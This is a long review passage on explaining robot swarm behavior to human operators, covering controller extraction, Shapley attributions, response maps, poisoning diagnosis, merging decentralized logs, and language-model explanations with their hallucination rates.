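Sometimes the robots' program isn't available, for instance when the swarm belongs to someone else. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) describes an attempt to recover it from the robots' movements. Twenty simulated robots ran a hidden behavior tree with three leaves, drawn from nine types such as "move toward neighbors" and "move northeast". An evolutionary search then looked for a tree that produced similar motion, based on eight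 measures of the group, including its center, its spread and how close neighbors were.

The search recovered exactly the right tree in 75 of 100 cases. With four leaves it recovered 70, with five leaves 57, and with six leaves 43. Of the 37 trees that contained random motion, the search got that leaf wrong in 22, replacing it with "avoid collisions with neighbors" in 18 of those. If one leaf draws robots together and another pushes them apart, they jitter, which looks much like random motion from outside.

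Both trees would be easy to read, but one would be a false explanation, so a readable tree is guaranteed to be sound only if the robots run its rules. The test conditions also favored the search, which used the same simulator and the same nine leaves that had produced the motion. Alharthi and colleagues scored the trees by computer and did not show them to operators.

### Rules with degrees

Another readable controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, propose it for planning the missions of drone swarms. One of their sample rules postpones a task if the risk level is high and the task's priority is low. The software applies such rules in four steps:

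1. It turns each measurement into degrees. A battery at 70% might count as "sufficient" to degree 0.6 and "limited" to degree 0.4.
2. It works out how strongly each rule applies. If the risk is "high" to degree 0.8 and the priority "low" to degree 0.3, a common convention is to take the smaller number, so the rule applies with strength 0.3.
3. It combines the results of all the rules.
4. It turns the combination into one recommendation, with an explanation in words.

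Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, can then adjust the boundaries of terms like "high" and the weight of each rule, but it cannot change the rules themselves. The explanation comes from the same rules that produced the recommendation, which is an advantage over reasons made up afterward.

However, learning can change what the words mean. Suppose the boundary for "high risk" moves, so that a reading that used to count as high to degree 0.8 now counts only to degree 0.4. The explanation "postponed because the risk was high" would read the same as before, so an operator would still interpret "high" by the old definition learned in training. Özcan and colleagues recognize this tension and want to limit how far learning can move the boundaries. They also want the system to alert the operator when an unfamiliar situation makes its recommendation less reliable.

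This framework mostly avoids the gap between robot and group because a planning engine allocates the tasks. It can explain why a drone got a task, but not what emerges when many drones carry out their tasks and react to each other. The framework is still a proposal, and tests with drone operators are planned but not yet done.

Jin and colleagues instead explain the group directly, using an equation for the swarm's density. When they examined what the controller had learned in a foraging task, the equation's three terms described the whole sequence, from searching widely to gathering at the food to returning to the nest. An operator could understand "the robots have switched from searching to going home" without knowing about any individual robot. Jin and colleagues judged this from their own plots of the swarm's density, which is a much easier test than use by a busy operator.

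### Shapley values

If the controller is a neural network, reading it is hopeless, and engineers often estimate how much each input contributed to an action. A popular way to do this comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a shared result fairly. If $N$ is a set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ is the result that a subset $S$ achieves without the others, contributor $i$ receives

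$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

This is the average amount that $i$ adds, over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

Suppose either of two frisbee-pushing robots would score 0.04 alone, and both together would score 0.12. Whichever joins first adds 0.04 and the other adds 0.08, so each robot's Shapley value is the average, 0.06. The two values add up to the total, as Shapley values always do, but they don't show that a third of the total exists only because the robots push together.

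The contributors can also be a controller's inputs, in which case the result is the action. Then someone has to decide what the controller would do without an input, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, imagine a self-driving car that turns right at a junction after reading a road sign, which gives a direction and a distance. One version of the car picks a side at random if it can't read the direction. Another version turns right if it can read either item. With the whole sign in view, the two cars behave identically, but their Shapley values differ:

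| Assumption about missing inputs | Credit to the direction | Credit to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs the direction | 0.50 | 0 |
| Either item is enough | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Beechey and colleagues also separate an action from its outcome. In their example, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign explains why the car turned right but not how far it drove. In a swarm, an attribution may likewise correctly identify the sensor reading that made a drone turn without explaining why the search took an hour.

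### From one robot's turn to a herd

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a learned behavior from observation to individual action to group pattern. In their main experiment, simulated prey learned to escape from simulated predators. A prey lost a point when a predator touched it and received a small penalty for effort. It got no reward for staying near other prey, yet the prey formed herds.

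Mi and colleagues first computed Shapley values for the prey's inputs, using 50 prey over 500 time steps. The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how a prey turned. How hard the prey accelerated barely depended on any input. The two coordinates of the predator's position got different values, which looked odd because the simulated world was the same in every direction. The researchers attributed this to a directional bias in the data and to the way Shapley values depend on context.

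They then ran ablations, which means removing something to find out what stops working.

| Change | Did the prey still form groups? |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the orientations of neighbors | Yes, and they still aligned |
| Retrain without relative positions | No |
| Keep the trained network but fix acceleration at its maximum | Yes |

The ablations support the attributions, but fixing the acceleration tests the network that Mi and colleagues wanted to explain, while retraining produces a new network that may have learned a different way to manage. The original prey could therefore have used their neighbors' orientations even though the retrained prey didn't need them. If removing "relative positions" covers both predators and other prey, it also can't show which of them the herd depends on.

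To get from the individual to the group, Mi and colleagues drew an Agent Response Map. They placed an imaginary prey, which the others could not detect, at each point in the space, worked out what it would observe there, and recorded how the network would turn it. The map showed a sharp line where the turns switched direction. Near it, the network's output changed at a rate of about 40, compared with less than 5 elsewhere. The line coincided with the boundary between the predators' territories, where a prey is equally far from its two nearest predators.

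This is a plausible explanation of the herd. Each prey turns away from its nearest predator, and prey on opposite sides of the line turn in opposite directions, so they all end up along the line. The prey did gather there, staying within about 0.05 simulation units of the line. When the predators moved and stopped again, the prey gathered along the new line within 30 seconds.

The explanation has some gaps. The map shows only how a prey responds to a frozen scene, because the real prey can't react to the imaginary one. The prey also flocked when there were no predators, and therefore no line, although they aligned without moving closer together. Three older models with hand-written rules also kept prey fairly near the line, at a distance of about 0.10, so being near it is weak evidence for any one mechanism.

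In a second experiment, simulated robots learned to fill a shape such as a star. The map showed the output of the *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest in the empty center of the shape, and the peak moved to the edge as the center filled up. This matches the robots' behavior, but a different network steers them, and the critic serves to guide training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that attributing such an estimate to the inputs explains the estimate, not the agent's behavior or performance. Mi and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and did not test their maps on operators, who would probably need a much simpler picture.

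### Credit for whole robots

Shapley values could be used to measure each robot's contribution instead of each input's. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, did this for software agents in cooperative games. They replayed the game with and without an agent to find out what it contributed. To simulate the agent's absence, they left it idle, made it act at random or had it copy another agent's actions.

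Calculating a robot's exact contribution quickly becomes impossible as the swarm grows, because the robot could join any group of the others. In a swarm of 40 robots, there are $2^{39}$ such groups, or about 550 billion. Heuillet and colleagues therefore used a random sample of groups to estimate an agent's average contribution over many games. They say the method cannot explain a single run or action, so it couldn't be used to explain to an operator why the swarm stopped this afternoon.

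The method is even less informative when the robots are identical. If 40 robots run the same program and start at random positions, they are interchangeable. Shapley's rules give interchangeable contributors equal shares, so each robot would get one fortieth of the credit, whatever the swarm did. The method could identify a robot that consistently performed worse than the rest, but it could not explain how the healthy robots cooperate.

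*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) comes closer to what a swarm needs because it traces the effect of one agent's action through the other agents. In a grid world, a planner told an agent to pick up one object, and the researchers worked out what would have happened if the planner had named a different one. The whole effect of that change went through the agent's response, since the planner can't move anything itself. Changing the agent's own pickup had the same total effect, but part of it went through the environment. A similar analysis could show how much of a failed motor's effect on a swarm came from the neighbors' reactions, but it would require a simulator accurate enough to replay the mission with the motor working.

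### Signs of poisoned data

Attributions can also characterize a whole system. In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) used them to look for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false data to a model's training data. Their simulated drones formed teams to take measurements at points of interest. The researchers solved this problem for 10,000 starting arrangements and trained a random forest, a standard model, to predict the teams from the drones' positions. Then they mixed in false GPS positions and trained it again.

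With 40% of the data poisoned, the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 63%. Asadi and colleagues compared the average attributions of clean and poisoned models over 100 samples:

| Share of poisoned data | p-value of the difference from the clean model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 0.0007 |

According to the abstract, bad strategies become identifiable at 10%, but by this test the attributions had not clearly shifted even at 20%. The method also needs a model known to be clean, and anyone with such a model and clean test data could notice the drop in accuracy without attributions.

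The result explains little about the swarm. The attributions describe the random forest, which imitates the drones' decisions and gets about 10% of them wrong even when it is clean. A shift in the attributions shows that something has changed, but not which drone's position is false. Asadi and colleagues did not test the output with users, and it would suit a security analyst better than someone directing a search.

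### Separate logs without a shared clock

All these methods need records, and each robot in a swarm has only its own. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed how to combine these records when the robots share no clock. Each record gives the order of one robot's tasks. Their software links two records wherever the robots did a task together, because both must have finished it at the same moment.

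Suppose drone 1 searched a barn and drone 2 searched a shed, then both helped to lift a beam. Both searches came before the lift, but nobody can tell which search came first. The software leaves unknown orderings like this open and expresses them with the word "may". If another drone had searched a field at some unknown time, and an operator asked what has to happen before the drones lift the beam, the answer would add that the field *may* also need searching first.

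Boggess and colleagues proved that the combined diagram includes every logged task and never contradicts the order of tasks in a robot's log. The diagram is also compact. For nine simulated rescue robots with seven tasks, it had 8 nodes, compared with 534 when the researchers drew a separate graph of possible task sequences for each robot. But being careful about uncertainty can produce a sound explanation that an operator can do very little with. In a warehouse simulation with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that all 153 conditions in the explanation came out as "may" rather than "must".

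The proof also assumes that the logs are complete and accurate. If a drone's record of a task never arrives, the diagram omits the task and doesn't mark the gap with "may".

Of these methods, only this one has had its output tested by people outside the research team, and those people were not operators. The table also lists the records each method needs.

| Method | What it needs | Who has tested the output |
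|---|---|---|
| Behavior trees (Jones and colleagues) | The tree on each robot, its sensor readings, and a simulator for group effects | The researchers |
| Fuzzy rules (Özcan and colleagues) | The current rules, boundaries and weights, and the state of the drones | Nobody yet |
| Attributions and response maps (Mi and colleagues) | The trained network, and every robot's position at the same moment | The researchers |
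| Poisoning diagnosis (Asadi and colleagues) | A clean model to compare with | The researchers |
| Combined logs (Boggess and colleagues) | A complete list of tasks from each robot, in order | Two groups of 20 and 21 people recruited at universities |

The group of 20 answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the combined diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The group of 21 better predicted what the robots would do when the explanations included the uncertain conditions.

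### When records don't arrive

A robot's reason for acting can depend on a message between two robots that the operator never sees. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated ground robot that was on its way to fetch water to put out a fire. A drone discovered a closer source, and the software redirected the robot, cutting the estimated time for the job from 40 seconds to 23. To explain the change of destination, a system needs a record of the drone's discovery and both time estimates.

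Chen and colleagues' system has this information because it plans centrally and the robots send their discoveries to a shared panel. In a swarm without a central controller, the drone might tell only the ground robot next to it. If the link to the operator were down then, the operator would see a robot turn away from the water with no record of why.

Fetching records only when someone asks for them saves bandwidth but takes time. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a team of robots that explored underground spaces under one human supervisor. When he switched to a different robot, he often had to request its map or sensor data and wait for them before he could give it a new goal, which limited how quickly he could supervise the robots. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) reports that when information gets lost on the way, operators perform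 worse, are less aware of the situation, trust the system less and have a higher workload.

Missing records also make simple numbers misleading. Suppose 30 of 40 robots have reported, and 18 of them classify a shape as a person. A display might show 60% agreement. But the other ten robots could all agree or all disagree, so the true share is somewhere between 45% and 70%. In general, if $k$ of the $m$ robots that reported agree, out of $n$ in total, then

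$$\frac{k}{n} \le \text{true share} \le \frac{k + (n - m)}{n}$$

The ten silent robots may well be silent because they are behind a hill or damaged, and so have a different view of the shape from the rest, or none at all. "18 of the 30 robots that reported" is therefore a safer statement than "60%". Longo points out that how a system fuses and aggregates its data determines what it can explain on the operator's screen. If the software keeps only the 60%, nobody can work out afterward how many robots it left out.

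Even when every robot has reported, the combined reports can give a false picture. For example, a drone may report that it is holding a relay position in the east, then leave when another drone takes over. The second drone reports its position, but the first drone's next message is lost. A display that uses the latest report from each drone will then show two drones at the relay, although only one is there. Both reports were true when sent, but an explanation based on the display, such as "the west is short of drones because two are guarding the relay", would be wrong.

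This problem is particularly serious for a response map, which depends on where all the robots are at one moment. A drone flying at 10 meters per second may be 300 meters from the position it reported 30 seconds ago. In a simulator, the researchers know every position exactly, so their results don't show how well the method works when reports arrive late.

### Dating an explanation or withholding it

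Part of an explanation can go out of date. "Six drones landed at 14:02 because an aircraft was approaching" stays true if the records behind it were right, but "The drones are waiting for the aircraft to pass" may be false within a minute. Software could keep the statement about the past and either timestamp or remove the one about the present.

How long data stays usable depends on how quickly the thing it describes changes. A drone's position is out of date after a few seconds and its battery level after a few minutes, while the rules in its controller may stay the same for the whole mission. A single time limit for all data would therefore reject good explanations along with bad ones.

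An outdated explanation can be worse than none, which is a reason to withhold it. If the screen still shows that the drones are waiting for an aircraft, an operator may leave them on the ground long after the aircraft has gone, when a fault is keeping them there. But a system that withheld every doubtful explanation would show none whenever links failed, which is often when operators most want one.

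A reasonable compromise is to show the facts with their times and withdraw the claim about the cause. The message might read, "At 14:02 the eastern group had stopped, and its drones had lost contact with one another. The group has not reported since." The operator can then decide whether to wait, send another drone to look or call the group back. Similarly, Özcan and colleagues plan to flag low confidence, and Boggess and colleagues use "may", but neither approach accounts for the age of the data. None of these researchers compared dated explanations with undated ones, or with no explanation, so it is unknown which would serve operators best.

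The timestamp on the message should record when the robot made the observation. A report may wait for several minutes on a drone that has lost its link, and if the software timestamps it on arrival, old information will look current.

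## Can a language model tell the operator why the swarm acted?

In the middle of a rescue, operators need an explanation in a sentence and can't do much with a Shapley value or a response map. A large language model, a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text, can produce that sentence and answer follow-up questions. However, it can produce an equally fluent sentence without the relevant facts.

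Language models can turn an operator's words into commands for a swarm, or give the operator written reasons for the swarm's behavior. Most recent work is about commands.

### From words to commands

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) used a language model to turn spoken or typed commands into behavior trees. A separate program checks each tree and rejects any that contain an action outside a fixed list. After extra training on 2,063 pairs of commands and trees, the model produced acceptable trees for 72% of 50 test commands without seeing an example first, up from 0% before the training. An acceptable tree is one the robots could run, even if it didn't do what the operator wanted. The checking program counts any explanatory text in the model's output as a failure.

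In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to turn an operator's speech or drawings into a plan for a drone swarm. In a simulated search, this cut completion time by about 64% and operators' reported workload by about 43% compared with a conventional command interface. These results don't show whether the operators understood why the drones acted as they did.

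Other projects have similar aims. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) starts from mission objectives in ordinary language. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025), the operator assigns a task and the model sets how centralized the drones' control is. *MinionsLLM* (2025) also translates language into control, and notes that it is unclear which rules each robot should follow for a desired group behavior to emerge.

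*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) presents a system that reports a robot's status to the user but gives no reasons. The user types keywords such as "move" and "patrol", chooses one of four suggested commands or writes another, and sends it to one of three wheeled robots. The display then shows whether the robot has received the command and carried it out.

Even these status messages can mislead. When a user sent the command "run right", one part of the system logged "Execute 'run right'" and another logged "Patrol mode activated". An operator who saw only the second message would have expected the robot to patrol. The system also rates each user's satisfaction from low to very high, but it calculates the rating with a formula. Eumi and colleagues have not yet run a large user study.

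*Language-Based Swarm Perception* (2026) comes a little closer to explanation. Its robots identify people by exchanging written descriptions instead of lists of numbers. A person can read and search these descriptions to learn what the swarm has seen, but they don't include the robots' reasons for acting. LLM2Swarm, described below, is the main attempt to let an operator question a swarm. The most detailed work on putting reasons into words concerns much smaller groups.

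### From behavior to reasons

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, wanted to explain agents with unreadable controllers, such as neural networks, using only the situations the agents met and the actions they took. Their method has three steps:

1. Software trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. The software also looks at the situations that the tree's own choices lead to, adds them to the training data and trains the tree again.
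2. To explain an action, the software traces the path through the tree that leads to it. For an agent moving east, the path might consist mostly of checks for unexplored rooms.
3. The software turns this path into text and puts it in a prompt, together with a description of the environment and some worked examples. A language model then writes the explanation.

Zhang and colleagues call the path a behavior representation. The language model then only has to put into words the conditions that the software has already found. If the path includes only conditions about unexplored rooms, for example, the model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble it can see.

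The researchers tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms and two agents. An engineer cleared rubble, and a medic rescued the victims underneath. Each agent followed one of three strategies: explore every room first, deal with rubble and victims as soon as they appear, or follow a fixed route and ignore both. The language model received the path, some examples of the agent's past actions, or only what the agent could currently observe. The researchers checked by hand whether each explanation gave the right strategy and whether it contained hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

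| What the language model received | Right strategy, exploring agent in an ambiguous situation | Right strategy, fixed-route agent | Hallucination rate, fixed-route agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Examples of past actions | 0% | 5% | 57% |
| Current observation only | 0% | 0% | 30% |

In an ambiguous situation, an agent that explores first and an agent that rescues first would make the same move. Without the path, the language model tended to describe the agent as there to rescue. This worked well for agents that did put rescue first, whose strategy the model named correctly in 70% of ambiguous situations when given only the current observation. But the model also attributed a rescue purpose to the fixed-route agent, which ignored every victim.

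The percentages for the exploring agent come from only 20 explanations per row, and the language models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), could fit only five examples of past actions into the prompt. A current model could read thousands and would probably recognize the fixed route. But a single observation of a truly ambiguous situation doesn't contain the answer, so even a better model could at best report that the situation is ambiguous.

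Across the situations tested, hallucination rates ranged from 0% to 15% when the model was given the path and from 12% to 60% when it was given only the current observation. But fewer hallucinations did not come with more accurate predictions of the agent's next move. For the fixed-route agent, the model predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time from examples and only 40% from the path. The examples showed that the agent kept moving north and south, but the model never identified the reason. A false explanation could therefore pass a test that checks only whether it predicts the next action.

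Ten participants who could chat with the system often made the same assumption as the model, that the agent would rescue first. They found the chat helpful mainly when the agent didn't. A false explanation that mentions rescue may therefore sound right to an operator, because the operator shares the assumption that led the model to produce it.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) later tested the explanations on 29 people. Explanations based on the path raised participants' odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move about fourfold compared with no explanation, and did about as well as explanations by a human expert. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained hallucinations.

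The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not match the agent's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough to be useful, like the explanations people give for their pets' behavior. That is fair for everyday use, but an operator most needs an explanation when something unusual is happening, and a rough account may fail then.

Another problem for swarms is that each explanation covers only one agent's action. Suppose engineers applied the method to the gathering robots from Gauci and colleagues' experiments. The tree would quickly learn the two-line rule, and the language model could correctly write, "This robot is backing up because it doesn't see another robot." If an operator asked why four robots were stuck in two pairs, the path would show only that each robot's sensor was clear. The language model would have to get the rest from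 its general knowledge or make it up.

### Robots that each run a model

Another approach is to put a language model in every robot. In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) connected each robot in a simulated swarm to its own copy of GPT-4o. The robots wandered at random over a field, recorded whether they were on crops or weeds, and exchanged messages in English every ten seconds to work out which was more common.

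The operator can use two kinds of prompt. "Instruct" sends an order in ordinary language, such as to move to a certain place. With "Inform", one selected robot summarizes the robots' interactions, including what they are doing and their results so far.

The robots also reported faults that the prompt had not described, although it did include an instruction to discuss anything unusual. When the researchers disabled all the wheels, the robots reported that their positions weren't changing and suggested a problem with movement or sensors. When one robot detected only weeds, the others recommended investigating it. These messages are useful to an operator and suitably cautious about the cause, but Strobel and colleagues present them as demonstrations and did not measure how often the messages were right.

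A summary of the conversation also leaves out most of the reasons for the robots' behavior. An operator could not learn from it why the robots were all in one corner, because they moved at random and never discussed where to go. The models were instructed in the prompt to leave out their intermediate thoughts, so the messages contain conclusions without the steps behind them.

Strobel and colleagues argue that conversations in English make the swarm more transparent because people can audit them. Some evidence suggests that a transcript would still miss what matters. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), Ruan, Huang and colleagues tested 13 language models in simulated swarms. Each agent saw only a five-by-five patch of squares and could broadcast short messages to nearby agents. In several tasks, the messages an agent received predicted its next action better than what it saw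 did. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to the group's success, which was strongly related to how the agents moved and pushed together.

So an operator might learn from a transcript why one robot turned left, but little about why the group got stuck. This evidence is correlational, and newer models may make better use of their messages. Ruan and colleagues also saw an "information silo," in which a cluster of agents interacted with each other but failed to share important information with the rest. An operator who asked a robot in such a cluster what the swarm was doing would get a description of the cluster.

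Strobel and colleagues themselves note that if a swarm splits into groups that can't communicate, the groups' conversations may drift so far apart that they no longer understand each other when they meet again.

### Linking the robot to the group

The same three researchers returned to the subject in a viewpoint article, *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026). They discuss foundation models, which include language models and models that also process images or video. These could write the robots' controllers, or interpret each robot's sensor readings during a mission and choose its actions. The researchers also imagine a model explaining the swarm's intentions to injured people.

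The paper describes the micro-macro link as a fundamental challenge. Engineers want a certain group behavior but can program only individual robots, and foundation models typically have no training in how individual and group behavior are related. When a model writes a controller, the paper suggests running it in a simulator, measuring the group's behavior (for gathering, this could be the largest distance between any two robots), and sending the result back to the model to try again. According to the paper, the problem is likely to be harder when models operate the robots directly, because their outputs are less predictable. One option is to train the models further on feedback from simulations.

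Answering an operator's why-question means reasoning from the group's behavior back to the robots' rules, the reverse of predicting behavior from rules. A model that can't predict what a rule will do in a group of 40 robots is unlikely to be reliable at working out which rule, or which accident, produced the group's behavior. The article's proposals test whether a controller works rather than whether an explanation is true, although a simulator could test both.

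LLM2Swarm also suggests that a model could check the swarm's behavior by watching a video. In an informal test, ChatGPT-4o was given a video of robots moving at random and asked whether it showed successful flocking, and it answered yes. Some of the people in Walker's experiments made the same mistake. A model that makes it could explain coordination that never happened. The test was a single trial of a 2024 model and would be easy to repeat with a current one.

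According to the viewpoint, if a model hallucinates and calls a function that the robot doesn't have, the program usually fails with an error. An invented reason for the swarm's actions causes no error, so someone has to check for it.

### Catching an invented reason

The two-route swarm has 100 past passages on route A and 20 on route B. If the software gives a language model these counts and the operator asks why the swarm chose A, the model is likely to answer "Because A is faster", since that is why people usually choose a route.

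Engineers could begin by checking the controller. Deneubourg's rule doesn't use route length, so no robot compared the routes. Engineers can confirm this if the robots' logs show that no robot measured both. Route A's length could still have affected the outcome, because robots on a shorter route may return sooner and build up its trail faster without detecting that it is shorter.

Repeated simulation can settle this. Engineers would run the whole mission many times with the real routes, then many times with the routes made equally long, and compare how often A wins:

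$$\Delta = P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{real lengths}) - P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{equal lengths})$$

If length has no effect, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an effect smaller than about 14 points.

Even a large $\Delta$ would support only the explanation "A won because it is shorter". It would not support "the swarm wanted the faster route", because the robots would mostly keep to A even if B became shorter.

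Checking whether one robot's view is really the swarm's view is simpler. Suppose 25 of 40 robots have concluded that a field contains mostly crops, and the other 15 that it contains mostly weeds. If the operator questions one robot at random, there is a 37.5% chance of getting the minority view, perhaps worded as "we have found mostly weeds". Asking more robots helps:

| Robots asked | Chance that they all agree, hiding the split |
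|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 9% |

These figures assume that the operator can reach every robot. If the swarm has split and only one group is in radio contact, the robots that answer may all agree with each other. Counting the views in all the robots' logs after the mission would reveal the split.

The closest anyone has come to such checks is AXIS, a system for self-driving cars presented in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model queries a simulator about what would happen if, for example, another car were absent or had turned. The simulator reruns the scene with that change, and the model uses the results to choose another query or write an explanation. In one example, the car stayed in its lane when the simulator removed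 the car merging in front of it, which is good evidence that the merging car caused the lane change.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model compared the explanations with an expert's and scored them from 1 to 5. The average score rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for all five models that used AXIS. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published averages use the best-scoring explanation from several rounds, while a model without the simulator apparently had only one try. Each model's gain was also not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

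AXIS would need some changes for a swarm. The researchers don't know how well it would work with many more agents. Each simulated car also has a destination, so it is usually legitimate to explain the car's actions by a purpose. Simulations inform the explanation, but AXIS doesn't test the final wording against them.

Other researchers have produced results that could be used to check a language model's explanations. For example, if a model wrote that prey can form herds only by copying one another's direction, the retraining experiments by Mi and colleagues would contradict it.

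None of these teams has compared a language model's account of a whole swarm with the robots' logs or with repeated simulations. In a simple first test, researchers could give a model the tracks of gathering robots stuck back to back in pairs, with or without the two-line controller, and ask why the robots are in pairs. Since the researchers know the true answer, they could count how often its answers wrongly attribute the pairs to the robots wanting to stay together.

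## How many robots' explanations are cut down for one reader?

An operator who gets even a one-sentence explanation from every drone soon has too much to read. In *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021) showed 90 people videos of simulated delivery drones. In the busiest video, ten drones had 27 packages to deliver, and nine abnormal situations, such as a low battery or a damaged package, came up within 95 seconds.

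If each delivery produces only two messages, one when a drone sets off for the package and one when it picks it up, adding nine warnings makes 63 messages, or one every 1.5 seconds. Reading nine warnings of 18 words each would take 40 seconds at about four words a second, and the viewer also has to watch the map. So the swarm experts' complaint that explanations get harder as the number of robots grows already applies to ten robots. The operator of a larger fleet must also keep switching between single drones and the mission's goals, which, according to *FleetScape* (2026), can increase workload and reduce situation awareness.

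Mualla and colleagues want explanations to be parsimonious, meaning simple enough to take in but complete enough to make the situation clear. Their drones are a multi-robot system rather than a swarm, because each drone has its own goals and so can truthfully report a purpose. The researchers do sometimes call the drones a swarm, and nearby drones decide among themselves which one will take a package.

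### From a drone's beliefs to the operator's screen

The researchers' system is called HAExA, short for Human-Agent Explainability Architecture. Each drone runs a program that keeps a set of beliefs about its surroundings and a set of intentions, which are the things it has decided to do. If $B_{old}$ is the set of beliefs before an update and $B$ the set afterward, the change is

$$\Delta B = (B \setminus B_{old}) \cup (B_{old} \setminus B)$$

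or all the beliefs that the drone has gained or lost. The drone generates an explanation if the number of changed beliefs exceeds a threshold, or if the number of changed intentions does. If both changes are large, HAExA treats the situation as abnormal and the drone gives a contrastive explanation.

One of the article's examples concerns a drone that loses its package to another. With both thresholds set to 1 for illustration, it would go like this:

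1. Drone 1 is flying to package 1 when it finds out that drone 2 has delivered it. Drone 1 loses the belief that package 1 is waiting and gains the belief that another drone has delivered it. It also swaps its intention to deliver package 1 for an intention to deliver package 2. That makes two changes of each kind, so the situation is abnormal.
2. Drone 1 sends a raw explanation: "Drone 1 is heading for package 2 instead of package 1, because another drone has delivered package 1." In a normal situation it would report only where it was heading.
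3. A program called the assistant agent receives the raw explanations from all the drones. It removes contradictions and adds information that a single drone could not have. Here it could add that the other drone was drone 2. It can also turn a routine message into a contrastive one if it notices a problem that the drone missed.
4. The assistant filters the messages and shows the operator the rest.

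The filter can be static or adaptive. With a static filter, each drone gives its message a priority, and the assistant discards every message below a fixed threshold. If drone 1's change of plan has priority 4 and "drone 5 is charging" has priority 1, a threshold of 3 lets only the first message through.

An adaptive filter responds to how many messages there are. It has three thresholds, and developers have to find suitable values by experiment.

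| Number of messages | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Above the low threshold | Shortens contrastive explanations by dropping the "instead of" part |
| Above the middle threshold | Reduces the number of messages, if necessary by discarding some |
| Above the high threshold | Both |

(Read literally, any number above the middle threshold is also above the low one, so both steps would already apply there. The researchers presumably mean three separate ranges.)

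Nine abnormal situations in quick succession produce many messages, so the filter is most likely to drop the contrast when the drones are behaving most unexpectedly. Although filtering leaves the reader with less to read, every drone still has to use bandwidth to send its raw explanations to the assistant, and Mualla and colleagues assume a reliable network.

### How a contrast shortens an answer

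Dropping the "instead of" part saves a few words, but a contrastive question can save many more because it rules out most of the possible reasons. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that, like HAExA's drones, work with beliefs and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are left: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

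Winikoff also generated 1,000 random plans and compared the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. This is promising for large groups of robots, although each plan was for a single agent.

Shortening an explanation this way depends on guessing which alternative the user has in mind. Winikoff tested explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone on people recruited online, and analyzed 104 responses. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The software contrasted this with tossing the pancake, so its explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

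Users may need new vocabulary to ask about a plan. *Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems* describes a system for underwater vehicles that lets people ask questions in terms such as distance traveled and proximity. In a small qualitative study, these terms helped users get more useful information from the explanations.

HAExA always contrasts a drone's new plan with its old one. This is a sensible guess at what the operator wants to know if they were watching drone 1. But an operator who wants to know why package 3 is still waiting needs an explanation that covers all ten drones, and no single drone's change of plan can provide it.

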